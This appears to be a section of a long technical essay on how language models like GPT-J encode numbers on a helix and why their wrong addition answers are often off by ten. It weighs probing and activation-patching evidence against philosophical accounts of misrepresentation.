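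A model whose task is to predict text could do so using states that represent the world, or using states that match only the statistics of words. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would adjust the geometry of a model's internal states to match the structure of the world more closely, then adjust it to match the statistical structure more closely, and see which change improved the model's performance more. The experiment works only where the two structures differ.

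He discusses a partial precedent by Chen and colleagues (2023), who studied two language models' states for cities. Pushing the states away from the positions that a probe associated with the cities' true locations made the models much worse at naming the right country. Chen and colleagues did not test a rival correspondence, and they scored the answers for truth although both models had been trained only to predict text.

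Williams doesn't apply the proposal to arithmetic, but a rival correspondence exists there too. Fu and colleagues found some of the helix code's periods in the frequencies of numbers in text, so some of the code's regularity might come from how often people write certain numbers. The ability to add by combining angles is better evidence that the code corresponds to the numbers themselves, because frequencies alone don't explain why combining two numbers' angles would give the angle of their sum. Nobody seems to have run Williams's comparison on a model's number states.

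### Instance errors and scheme errors

If the helix code can misrepresent numbers, it can do so in two ways. In an instance error, the code is sound, but the system is in the state for the wrong number on one occasion. In a scheme error, the relations among the coding states do not match the relations among numbers.

A circle with ten positions can show both kinds of error. Suppose the digit d belongs at 36d°, the network adds two digits by adding their angles, and the readout converts the resulting position into a digit. The table shows how either kind of error can make the network output 6 for 3+4.

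| Case | Angle for 3 | Angle for 4 | Combined angle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 108° | 144° | 252° | 7 |
| Instance error: the 3 lands on the position for 2 | 72° | 144° | 216° | 6 |
| Scheme error: 6 and 7 have swapped positions | 108° | 144° | 252° | 6 |

In the third case, the code always places 6 at 252° and 7 at 216°, and the readout decodes them accordingly. Each digit still has its own position, so a network that looked up every answer in a list would be unaffected by the swap, just as the watching bees would be unaffected by a scrambled code. But a network that adds angles relies on consecutive digits being equally spaced, and it would get 42 of the 100 pairs of digits wrong. For example, it would answer 8 to 6+1, because 252° plus 36° is 288°, the position of 8.

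A scheme error therefore leads to mistakes with the same numbers in many different sums. To find one, researchers have to compare different sums that involve the same numbers or have the same answer, since repeating one sum gives the same scores each time. They could also move the misplaced states to evenly spaced positions, adjust the readout to match, and see whether the errors disappear. The break in GPT-J's states at 100 may be a scheme error.

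The objection from misrepresentation still applies if too little of the correspondence holds. With two digits swapped, most of the circle still matches the order of the digits, just as most of a map still matches a town when one building is misplaced. If all ten positions were scrambled, adding angles would rarely give the right digit, and the network would have no correspondence to use. It would then be more reasonable to conclude that the circle doesn't represent digits by its structure than that it misrepresents them.

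### Three verdicts on a wrong sum

When a model answers 52 to 37+25, three verdicts on the helix code are possible.

The code misrepresents the sum when the answer helix's target is the exact sum, 62, but its content is 52. On the circle of period 100, the helix then lies at 187.2°, the position for 52, instead of 223.2°, the position for 62. The fault may be an instance error or a scheme error.

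**Readout failure.** The answer helix is in the right state for 62, and the later layers still give the highest score to 52.

On one view, the features never stood for the exact sum. The circle of period 10 might represent only that the answer ends in 2, and the other parts only that it is around 60. Both are true of the correct sum, 62, so no part of the code is false even though the model's answer is wrong. On a related proposal, the whole wrong answer is a correct answer to some other question.

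Activation patching is the most direct way to choose between the first two verdicts. Researchers would take sums the model gets wrong, replace the answer helix with the fitted state for the right answer, and record the output.

| Verdict | What a probe finds in the answer helix | Effect of inserting the fitted state for 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation by the code | 52 | The answer changes to 62 |
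| Readout failure | 62 | The answer stays at 52 |
| Different content | A last digit of 2 and a rough size | The answer still ends in 2 but may not be 62 |

A probe alone could make a misrepresentation look like a readout failure if it decoded the correct sum, 62, from information that the readout doesn't use. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments don't show which of the two caused GPT-J's errors, because they left out the sums it got wrong.

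The first verdict also requires checking the operands. If the model had represented 37 as 27, the later steps could have correctly added 27 and 25 to get 52. The answer helix would still misrepresent the actual sum, 62, but the error would have occurred before the addition. Inserting the right state for 37 at the first operand would then correct the answer.

The third verdict is the hardest to test. It would gain some support if wrong answers kept the property that a feature is supposed to represent, such as the last digit. It would also gain some if the answer stayed the same when researchers shifted the line and the circle of period 100 from 62 to 64 and left the short circles alone. Neither result would be conclusive, because a readout that combined all the parts to recover an exact number might tolerate a shift of that size. Sums that the model gets right could provide stronger evidence.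 If the answer helix did not separate 62 from 52 even in those sums, some other part of the network would have to supply the difference.

The first two verdicts can also both be partly correct. If the correct sum is 62, the answer helix might end up between the positions for 52 and 62, slightly closer to 62, and the readout might still choose 52. The state would then be inaccurate, though a better readout would have recovered the sum. Because accuracy comes in degrees, researchers would have to measure how far the state is from the right position and how large a displacement the readout tolerates on sums that the model gets right.

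## Why is GPT-J most often wrong by exactly ten?

GPT-J gets 19.5% of sums wrong when it adds two numbers below 100. More than half of its wrong answers are numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of these were ten too small and 27.9% were ten too large. A number drawn at random from the possible answers, 0 to 198, would be exactly ten away only about 1% of the time. Counting the answers that are not numbers, off-by-ten errors make up at least a third of all GPT-J's wrong answers.

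Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found a similar pattern with operands up to 260. They gave GPT-J four worked examples in each prompt, and 93% of its errors were multiples of ten. The figure was 73% for Microsoft's Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM 2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do well on such sums, so their percentages may come from few errors. But Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 makes many off-by-one errors on longer numbers where a carry passes between tokens.

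### Distances between numbers on the helix

The helix formula explains part of the pattern. Two points on a circle of radius 1 that are an angle θ apart have a squared distance of 2(1 − cos θ). On the circle of period T, two numbers that differ by d are an angle of 2πd/T apart. Suppose that all four circles have radius 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and ignore the line for now. The squared distance between the states for n and n + d is then

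D²(d) = Σ 2(1 − cos(2πd/T)), summed over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

| Difference d | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 1.382 | 0.382 | 0.004 | 5.768 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.618 | 1.382 | 0.016 | 5.016 |
| 5 | 4.000 | 0 | 4.000 | 0.098 | 8.098 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.382 | 1.382 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.000 | 4.000 |

In this simplified code, the squared distance between the states for two numbers is about 5.77 if the numbers are neighbours and 0.38 if they are ten apart. The closest states to that of 62 are those of 52 and 72, followed by those of 42 and 82. Every number that ends in 2 is closer to 62 than any number that doesn't, because the circle of period 100 adds at most 4 to the squared distance, while the three short circles add at least 5 whenever the last digits differ.

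Suppose the correct sum is 62 and the three short circles are at the right positions for it, but the circle of period 100 is at the position for 55. No number fits all four positions. If the readout scores each candidate by how well its ideal state matches the actual one, 52 scores highest, because it ends in 2 and is only three away from 55, while 62 is seven away. Any error between 5 and 15 on the period-100 circle would likewise make the answer wrong by exactly ten.

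### Unequal circles and the line

The real code is less lopsided. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured the sizes of the circles at the start of GPT-J and found that they generally increase with the period. The circle of period 100 therefore counts for more than it does in the table. The line also separates numbers that are far apart. If the circle of period T has radius r(T) and each step along the line has length s, the squared distance becomes

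D²(d) = s²d² + Σ r(T)² · 2(1 − cos(2πd/T)).

The line adds s² to the squared distance between numbers that differ by one and 100s² between numbers that differ by ten. The values below are invented, but the larger radii follow the trend that Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

| Radii for periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Step on the line | D² for d = 1 | D² for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 5.77 | 0.38 |
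| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 5.78 | 1.38 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 13.03 | 6.11 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25 | 13.09 | 12.36 |

In the last row, a number is almost as far from its neighbours as from the numbers ten away. If the circles have equal radii, the two distances are equal when each step on the line is about 0.23 times the radius. The geometry therefore predicts off-by-ten errors only if the steps on the line are fairly small compared with the radii.

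Measurements of GPT-J's whole states give mixed evidence on whether numbers ten apart have similar states. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the states for 0 to 99 after the first layer and found a striking repetition every ten numbers. But the distance between two states also keeps growing as the numbers move apart, though more and more slowly. The line partly overlaps with one axis of the circle of period 100, so their contributions to the distance don't simply add up, and the distance between the states of two numbers ten apart depends on where they are on the circle.

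These measurements describe the operands at the start of the network, but the off-by-ten errors depend on the answer helix and on how heavily the readout weights each part of it. If the readout weighted the line heavily, errors between 62 and 52 would be rare, however small the line was in the state, but they would be common if the readout gave the line little weight.

Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the long periods keep models from confusing numbers that are ten apart. They trained GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on addition until it answered 99.74% of new sums correctly. They then filtered its layers' outputs so that waves of some periods no longer contributed to the scores of the possible answers.

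- When they removed the waves with periods longer than about ten from the MLPs, accuracy fell to 35.9%. The wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 and still had the right last digit.
- When they removed the shorter waves from the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78.4%, and every error was smaller than 6.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a GPT-2-XL from scratch on addition alone. Its number embeddings had no regular waves. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and all its answers were within 2 of the right one. So a model's mistakes depend on which parts of the code it has. Because the filters changed every layer at once, we can't tell from them where in GPT-J the off-by-ten errors begin.

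### Why a line would do worse

Off-by-ten errors are partly a side effect of representing numbers in a way that gets the last digit right. To illustrate this, Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated how well GPT-J could add if it used only a line. They took the first 50 principal components of its internal states for 0 to 99 after the first layer and fitted a line to them. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997). They then added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line, and counted a sum as correct if the result was closer to the position of the right answer than to any other.

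For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%. A rough calculation shows how such a good fit can lead to such poor addition. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 28.9, so if 0.3% of their variance is noise, each number's position is typically off by about 1.6. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum of two numbers is typically off by about 2.2. The answer is right only if the total error is less than 0.5, which happens about 18% of the time.

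Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles work as an error-correcting code, in which redundant information makes up for imprecise states. The circles correct small errors well. For example, if the state for 62 drifts slightly towards the state for 63, the circles of periods 2 and 5 still clearly favour 62. But circles that repeat every ten numbers or sooner can't correct errors in a number's rough size, so the line and the circle of period 100 still have to be accurate to within about five.

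The experiment tested only the simplest use of a line, on states from the first layer, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call its results preliminary. The results are good evidence that GPT-J needs something more precise than a line, but they do not show that the circles developed in training to provide that precision.

### A missed carry or a flawed readout

The distances explain why a wrong answer would tend to be off by ten, but not where in the network the error happens. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether GPT-J fails to carry when it builds the answer helix, or builds the right helix and then converts it into scores incorrectly.

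If GPT-J answers 52 to 37+25 because it missed the carry from 7+5, its answers should be ten too small mostly on sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more. They checked this with a chi-squared test, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. They found no significant evidence that last digits summing to more than 10 were more common when the answer was ten too small than otherwise. They conclude that this falsifies the missed-carry hypothesis.

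The test seems strong enough for that purpose. Of the 100 pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more. If missed carries caused all the answers that were ten too small, all of those answers would come from these 45 pairs. More than 440 of GPT-J's answers were ten too small, so the test would probably have detected missed carries if they had caused even a fifth of these errors. The prediction is about last digits that sum to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark report testing sums of more than 10. If they meant this literally, they counted 9 of the 45 carrying pairs, such as 7 and 3, as not carrying. That would weaken the test slightly but probably not hide a large effect.

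To study the readout, Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the 693 neurons that most directly affect the scores, which account for 80% of the neurons' direct effect. They applied the logit lens to each neuron, converting its output straight into scores for possible answers. Most of these neurons raise and lower the scores in a repeating pattern, often with the same period as the part of the helix to which they respond. A period of 200 was also common. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model may use it to separate numbers below 100 from those above, since numbers 100 apart have the same positions on all four circles of the helix.

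The neurons' patterns were too complex to describe with simple waves, so Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at GPT-J's final scores for all the answers from 0 to 198. These had two clear features:

- The scores rise and fall with a period of 10. If the right answer is 62, then 52 and 72 also get high scores.
- The scores tend to fall as the numbers get larger, so GPT-J has a bias towards smaller answers.

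They argue that the first feature makes off-by-ten errors likely, and that the second explains why the answer is more often ten too small than ten too large. It would also explain why GPT-J makes most of its mistakes on sums with larger operands.

The simplified code shows how these features could work together. With equal radii and no linear component, 62 gets the highest possible score, 4.00. The numbers 52 and 72 score 3.81, 42 and 82 score 3.31, and 61 and 63 score only 1.12. If the score also drops by between about 0.02 and 0.05 for each increase of one in the candidate answer, then 52 overtakes 62 but 42 does not overtake 52, and the answer is exactly ten too small.

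A bias towards smaller answers can't explain the answers that are ten too large, which make up more than a quarter of the numeric errors. Those need another source of error, such as noise in the rough size of the sum. In the simplified code without the bias, 52 or 72 scores higher than 62 when the position on the circle of period 100 is off by more than five numbers in either direction. With a bias that lowers the scores by 0.01 per number, an error of about 2.4 is enough to produce 52, but producing 72 takes an error of about 7.6. Noise that is equally likely to go either way would then produce more answers that are ten too small, as GPT-J does.

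### Other ways to build the wrong answer helix

Errors of ten could still come from a faulty answer helix even if they don't come from missed carries. A missed carry is unlikely in a network that uses the Clock algorithm, because the algorithm has no separate carrying step. On the circle of period 100, 37 is at 133.2° and 25 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 223.2°, the position of 62, so the tens digit is correct without computing 7+5. Adding the two numbers' positions on the helix's line also gives 62 without a carry.

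An imprecise rotation is the more natural explanation. If the MLPs that build the answer helix turned the circle of period 100 to 195° instead of 223.2°, the angle would correspond to about 54 instead of 62, and the readout would probably produce 52. This error doesn't depend on whether the last digits carry, so the chi-squared test would find no association. An attention head could cause the same mistake by copying a blurred version of 37 to the last position. Wen and colleagues' noise account of carries has the same general form.

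In all these cases, the answer helix would misrepresent the sum. The carry test therefore rules out one of several ways the helix could be wrong, and the others are at least as plausible as a flawed readout. Kantamneni and Tegmark present the flawed readout as a hypothesis in their blog post, but their argument for it starts by ruling out a missed carry, which supports a flawed readout only if there are no other possibilities.

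The evidence from the scores is also ambiguous. The analysis covers all the sums, and GPT-J gets about four fifths of them right, so a period of 10 in the scores is normal. An accurate readout of an accurate answer helix would also score numbers ten apart similarly, as in the simplified code. If the answer helix were in the state for 52, the scores would have a period of 10, with the highest peak at 52. The periodic pattern explains why answers are often wrong by ten, whichever part of the network causes the errors.

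The bias towards smaller answers seems more likely to come from the readout. Small numbers are common in text, so a model trained to predict text might learn to favour them when its prediction is uncertain. But the answer helix could also cause a bias, for example if its line consistently falls short on large sums. Nearly half of the 10,000 sums have an answer of 100 or more, so the break in GPT-J's states at 100 might also cause errors on large sums.

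### The evidence on wrong answers

Kantamneni and Tegmark patch only the sums that a model gets right. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), a patching study of how Llama 3 writes its answers, also keeps only pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, so that the model's mistakes don't confuse the results. This is sensible for studying how a model adds, but it excludes the cases that could show how adding fails.

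*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to an answer. It argues that models add with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first operand or an answer between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the numbers that fit its pattern. To find out why this method sometimes fails, the researchers compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly.

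Nikankin and colleagues first checked whether the wrong answers came from a shortage of relevant neurons. On average, prompts with wrong answers had more relevant neurons than prompts with right answers, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The researchers conclude that the main problem is weak support for the right answer, not missing heuristics.

This result also fits either explanation. If the state for the sum is correct, weak support for 62 means that the later neurons process it badly. If the state is closer to 52, the same neurons would support 62 only weakly because they respond accurately to the wrong state. The difference was also slight, and the comparison covered a different model with more complex MLPs. Probes can help check what a state contains when the answer is wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that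 probes on other models can decode both the model's wrong answer and the right one.

### An experiment on the failed sums

No published study seems to have replaced GPT-J's answer helix with the fitted one on the sums it gets wrong. GPT-J makes enough mistakes for the experiment to be practical, with more than 440 answers that are ten too small and more than 270 that are ten too large. It could run as follows:

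1. Fit the formula for the answer helix at layer 19, where the readout begins, using only sums that GPT-J gets right. Set some of these sums aside as a control.
2. For each failed sum, measure the position of the state on each circle and on the line. If the right answer is 62 and GPT-J answered 52, check whether the position on the circle of period 100 is closer to 223.2° or to 187.2°.
3. Replace the helix part of the state with the fitted state for 62, leave everything else unchanged, and run the remaining layers.
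4. Do the same on the control sums, to find out how often the replacement itself spoils a right answer.

The control matters because the fitted helix only approximates the real state. If it made 10% of the right answers wrong, 90% would be the highest repair rate to expect on the failed sums.

A variant would avoid the formula. GPT-J may answer 52 for 37+25 but correctly answer 30+32, which has the same sum. Researchers could swap the states at the equals sign between the two problems. If 30+32 then produces 52 and 37+25 produces 62, the error has moved with the state, and the answer helix was probably wrong. If neither answer changes, the fault probably lies in something the swap left in place. The states also contain traces of the operands, so swapping only the helix part would be cleaner.

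If the fitted state for 62 failed to correct the answer, the cause could still be unclear. The operands and a few attention heads also influence the later MLPs, so the error could come from them rather than from misreading the helix. Repeating the replacement at each layer from 14 to 27 would help locate the problem.

An analysis should also separate answers that are ten too large from those that are ten too small. The two may have different causes, since the bias towards smaller numbers could only explain the ones that are too small.

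### Can a readout misread the same state every time?

If the experiment found the right answer helix on most of the failed sums, the errors would normally count as readout failures. But Millikan's theory ties content to a history of successful use, which makes it less clear that a readout can consistently misread a state.

If GPT-J misreads a state only occasionally, we can still tell what the state stands for. For example, 63 addition problems with two numbers below 100 have the answer 62. If GPT-J gets 50 of them right and answers 52 to the other 13, the correct answers establish that the state stands for 62, and the other 13 are misreadings.

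The bias towards smaller answers raises the possibility of a more regular failure. Suppose that GPT-J answered 170 to all 19 sums that add up to 180, even though its answer helix was in the same state each time and the state fitted the formula for 180. That state would never have led to a right answer. There are three ways to describe its content:

- **It stands for 170**, because that is the answer the readout produces from it. But 170 was never a successful answer to these sums, so a history of success can't give the state this content.
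- **It has no definite content**, because the readout has never used it successfully. GPT-J would then simply lack a working code for 180, and its readout would not be misreading anything.
- **It stands for 180**, because the successful uses of the other states establish a rule that also covers this one. By the rule in Shea's simplified bee dance, seven waggles would mean about 43 metres even if bees had always flown the wrong distance after seven.

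The third description seems to fit GPT-J best, partly because the readout doesn't handle each number separately. The readout neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined typically raise the scores of many numbers at once, in repeating patterns. A neuron that helps produce 180 also helps produce other numbers that end in 0, and GPT-J gets many of those right.

The way models learn also supports this description. When a sum in the training text ends in 180, training slightly raises the score of 180, even if 170 still scores higher. The readout has therefore received many small corrections towards 180 and, at least on these sums, none towards 170. Calling this successful use is a stretch, because the readout would never have produced the right answer, but the corrections do explain why the state would be *supposed* to lead to 180.

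A consistent misreading would also be somewhat surprising, because training adjusts the earlier layers together with the readout. If the readout always turned the state for 180 into 170, the earlier layers could learn to produce the state for 190 instead, and the answer would be right. On Millikan's theory, the state at the position for 190 would then mean 180 in these sums.

How much this problem affects GPT-J depends on how regular its errors are. Grouping the 10,000 sums by correct answer would show whether GPT-J almost always gets any particular answer wrong. It makes more mistakes on larger sums, but these could still be spread over many answers that it usually gets right. In that case, each state would have its own history of success, and the exceptions would easily count as misreadings under Millikan's theory.

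## Can a model hold the right number and still give the wrong answer?

GPT-J's errors leave this question open, but researchers have probed several other models on problems those models get wrong. The probe results don't settle whether a model misrepresented a number or misread it, because a probe can miss a number the model represents or detect one it doesn't represent.

### Decoding the operands

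The probe that Kadlčík and colleagues used on number embeddings works in three steps:

1. A learned matrix compresses the embedding into 100 values.
2. A fixed table of sines and cosines gives every number from 0 to 999 its own pattern, and another learned matrix converts these patterns into the same 100-value format.
3. The probe compares the compressed embedding with all 1,000 patterns and outputs the number whose pattern matches best.

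The probe can decode 42 without being trained on its embedding, as long as that embedding fits the pattern of the others. Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested the probe on each group in turn. A probe of the same design that used binary digits instead of waves did consistently worse, so the learned matrices alone don't explain the original probe's success.

One control shuffled the embeddings, which kept every embedding but broke the match between their arrangement and the order of the numbers. Accuracy then fell to zero, so the probe must rely on that match, not on peculiarities of single embeddings.

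### Errors with undecodable operands

Kadlčík and colleagues then asked the models to add pairs of numbers from 1 to 499 and to subtract pairs of numbers below 1,000. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the probe had failed to decode either operand.

| Model | Addition: error rate | Addition: errors with an undecodable operand | Subtraction: error rate | Subtraction: errors with an undecodable operand |
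|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The shares are hard to interpret because Kadlčík and colleagues don't report how many correct answers also involve an undecodable operand. If the probe failed on many of a model's numbers, some of them would appear in wrong answers by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the highest share, 41%, because the probe would have to miss about 23% of the numbers for that many sums to include an undecodable operand.

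The chance level can be estimated for Llama 3 1B because Kadlčík and colleagues list the four numbers that the probe got wrong: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 is in the range they used for addition, and it appears in 0.4% of the sums. If the probe failed on the same numbers in both analyses, undecodable operands are about eleven times as common among the errors as expected by chance. In subtraction, however, 0.6% of the problems contain 4, 977 or 999, and these problems account for only 0.39% of the errors. Both tasks use the same embeddings, so it's puzzling that a misplaced 4 would do so much harm in addition and so little in subtraction.

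A model may correctly represent a number that a probe can't decode. OLMo 2 32B adds almost perfectly, although the probe does poorly on its embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues found that, for days and months, their probe erred only on the first item in the list, even when they reversed the order. They suspect that the probe itself fails at zero, which might also explain why 0 is among Llama's four undecodable numbers.

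### Repairing four embeddings

If an embedding misrepresents its number, correcting the embedding should reduce errors. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 1B. They froze the trained probe and adjusted the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 in small steps until the probe decoded them correctly. On additions with one of these numbers as an operand or the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. On multiplications, it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%.

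The repair is the best direct evidence that misplaced number states cause arithmetic errors, because it changes the states themselves. The probe alone shows only that undecodable numbers and mistakes tend to occur together. The probe had learned the right positions from the pattern of the other numbers, so the repair tests whether breaking that pattern causes errors. The errors it removed were probably scheme errors, because an embedding is the same in every prompt and these four did not fit the pattern of the rest.

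But the experiment covers only four embeddings in one small model, and Kadlčík and colleagues call its scale "anecdotal". About three quarters of the errors remained. They don't report moving four well-placed embeddings by a similar distance, which would show whether the benefit is specific to misplaced ones. The one-billion-parameter Llama model uses the same vector to read a number and to score it as an answer, so when the answer to a sum is one of the four numbers, part of the improvement may come from how the model scores the answer.

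In the three Llama models, the probe decoded both operands in 92% to 99% of the wrong additions, so most errors need another explanation. Kadlčík and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers in the two smallest models. The same attention heads were active in both cases, but the models gave their wrong answers a lower probability. The researchers suggest that failures differ from successes in degree rather than in kind.

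### Right results behind wrong answers

Štefánik and colleagues gave models prompts of the form "The result of 37 + 25 is" and trained a probe at each layer to decode the correct result rather than the operands. The table shows their findings for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Operation | Model's accuracy | Wrong answers for which some layer's probe found the right result | Right answers for which no layer's probe found it |
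|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | No errors to test | 1.4% |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% | 0.03% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% | 5.9% |

These figures support the idea that a model can have the right result and still answer wrongly, but they don't include any addition errors. The 56.8% figure is for subtraction, where the model was wrong only 0.2% of the time, so it may be based on few cases.

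The measure is also generous, because an error counts if the probe at any layer produces the right number. If probes at ten layers each had an independent 5% chance of doing so by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It would be useful to compare the measured rate with how often at least one layer's probe produces a particular wrong number that is as close to the model's answer as the right number is.

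Štefánik and colleagues also traced where correct results disappear. In over 10% of division cases, the probe could recover the correct result from the previous layer but not from the fifth. For each of the two operations, multiplication and division, they deleted the three layers with the most such losses, one at a time, and accuracy improved in four of the six cases. Removing layer 4 raised multiplication accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%, and each of the three deletions for division removed between 27% and 64% of the errors. They caution that the probes found very few correct results in the lower layers, which limits how widely the method applies.

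If one layer computes the right result and a later layer overwrites it, the state that reaches the readout is wrong. Strictly speaking, the error is then a misrepresentation rather than a readout failure.

In another experiment, Štefánik and colleagues blended the model's state with an artificial one that the probe decodes as the correct result. This corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division, depending on the model and layer. In those cases, the remaining layers could use a correct state, which suggests that their original input was wrong. The experiment gives little evidence of how the errors arose, because it changed the state in upper layers, where much of the computation is already complete.

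### Two answers in the same state

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tests addition directly in Gemma 2 2B, which reads numbers digit by digit, using pairs of three-digit numbers that sum to less than 1,000. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%, and all but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit. The researchers therefore decoded only that digit from the model's state at the equals sign, using 800 sums, about half of which the model had answered incorrectly.

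Researchers trained one set of probes to predict the digit the model would write and another to predict the correct digit. Each set included a circular probe, which projects the model's internal state onto a plane and converts its angle into a digit. In the last layers, the circular probes were about as accurate as more flexible ones, at around 92% for the model's digit and over 90% for the correct digit. A straight-line probe failed to predict either digit.

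The model got half of the sums wrong, so a probe that always found the model's own digit would find the correct one only about half the time. The probe for the correct digit had an overall accuracy of 90%, so even if it was right on every sum the model got right, it was also right on about 80% of the sums the model got wrong. The states for most wrong sums therefore contain enough information to decode both the wrong digit and the right one.

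A detector that combined the two kinds of information could predict whether the model's answer was correct with over 90% accuracy. The researchers used the same method on word problems and asked the model to redo the additions flagged as suspicious. This corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 flagged errors. The detector, rather than the model, used the information to flag these errors, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the correct digit.

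### When the probe does the adding

A probe may find the right answer by computing it. If the state at the equals sign records 37 along one direction and 25 along another, a linear probe that weights both directions equally will output 62, even though the model hasn't added the numbers and nothing in the state represents 62.

Adding two numbers is harder for a probe when they are represented as angles on a circle. To get the angle for 62 from the angles for 37 and 25, the probe must multiply sines and cosines, which a linear probe can't do. If a linear probe finds the sum on a circle, the model has probably done at least part of the addition. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the multiplication, so its success is weaker evidence.

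*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tests whether the probes are doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes with a hidden layer could already decode the digits of both operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could decode the correct answer well only in much deeper layers. The researchers argue that if the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the operands were available.

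A probe trained on 560 examples might learn to read single digits but not to add, especially with carries. But deeper layers could arrange the operands in a way that makes the last steps of the addition easier, which leaves a gap in the argument. The researchers don't claim that the state contains a clean representation of the correct answer. They think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information that the model fails to decode fully.

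In a deterministic model, the input fixes all later activations, so a probe may find the right answer in them even if the model never computed it. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore recommends reconstruction baselines, which measure how much of a probe's success the input alone could explain. For addition, researchers could train the same probe on the states of the two operands before the model combines them. If the probe found the right answer on failed sums as often there as in the deeper layers, its success in the deeper layers would be little evidence of what the model had computed.

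### Harding's three criteria

Even if a probe finds the sum in the model's activations without computing it itself, the model may not represent the sum. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and a test for each. Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition.

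- Information: the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe trained on some inputs succeeds on others.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task. Researchers test this by making the property harder to decode, while leaving other properties alone, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could be wrong about the property. On an input that the system gets wrong, researchers move the activations towards the true value, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented the property.

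For addition, the expected effect of correcting a model's internal state is fairly clear. If a model answers 52 to 37+25 and researchers correct only the part of the state that represents the tens, the answer should become 62. If it becomes 63, or a word, the intervention probably damaged something else.

The information criterion is easy to meet for sums, because any state from which 37 and 25 can be recovered contains enough information to determine 62. The amount of information in a state also doesn't determine whether the state is correct. If a model consistently swapped its states for 52 and 62, they would carry as much information as before.

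The use criterion therefore matters more, and models often don't use information that a probe can find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could decode the count from the parts of the state that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching the same parts did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

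*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 2 9B, using a probe that decodes whether a statement is true. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

Harding applies her criteria to patterns of activations over many inputs, so a state can represent 62 on an occasion when the later layers misread it, provided they normally use states of that kind. If the probe and the readout rely on different directions in the activations, the model may not use the decodable 62 to add. This is a real possibility for Gemma, because the researchers trained the probe for the correct digit on a set that included many wrong answers. That training favours any feature that distinguishes the correct digit from the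 digit the model gives, whether or not the readout responds to it.

A better test would be to train a probe only on sums that the model gets right and then apply it to the ones it gets wrong. If the probe decoded 62 when the model answered 52, the model's internal state would resemble the states that usually lead it to answer 62. That would be good evidence of a readout failure, particularly if removing the probe's directions also caused errors on sums the model had got right.

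The table applies the criteria to the experiments in this section.

| Experiment | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadlčík and colleagues: probe on the operands | Met | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kadlčík and colleagues: repair of four embeddings | Met for most numbers | Partly met | Partly met: 26% fewer errors on additions with those numbers |
| Štefánik and colleagues: probes on the results | Met | Not tested | Not tested |
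| Štefánik and colleagues: blending in the correct result | Met | Partly met | Partly met: up to 42% of errors corrected, but not in addition |
| *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* | Met for the hundreds digit | Not tested | Not tested |

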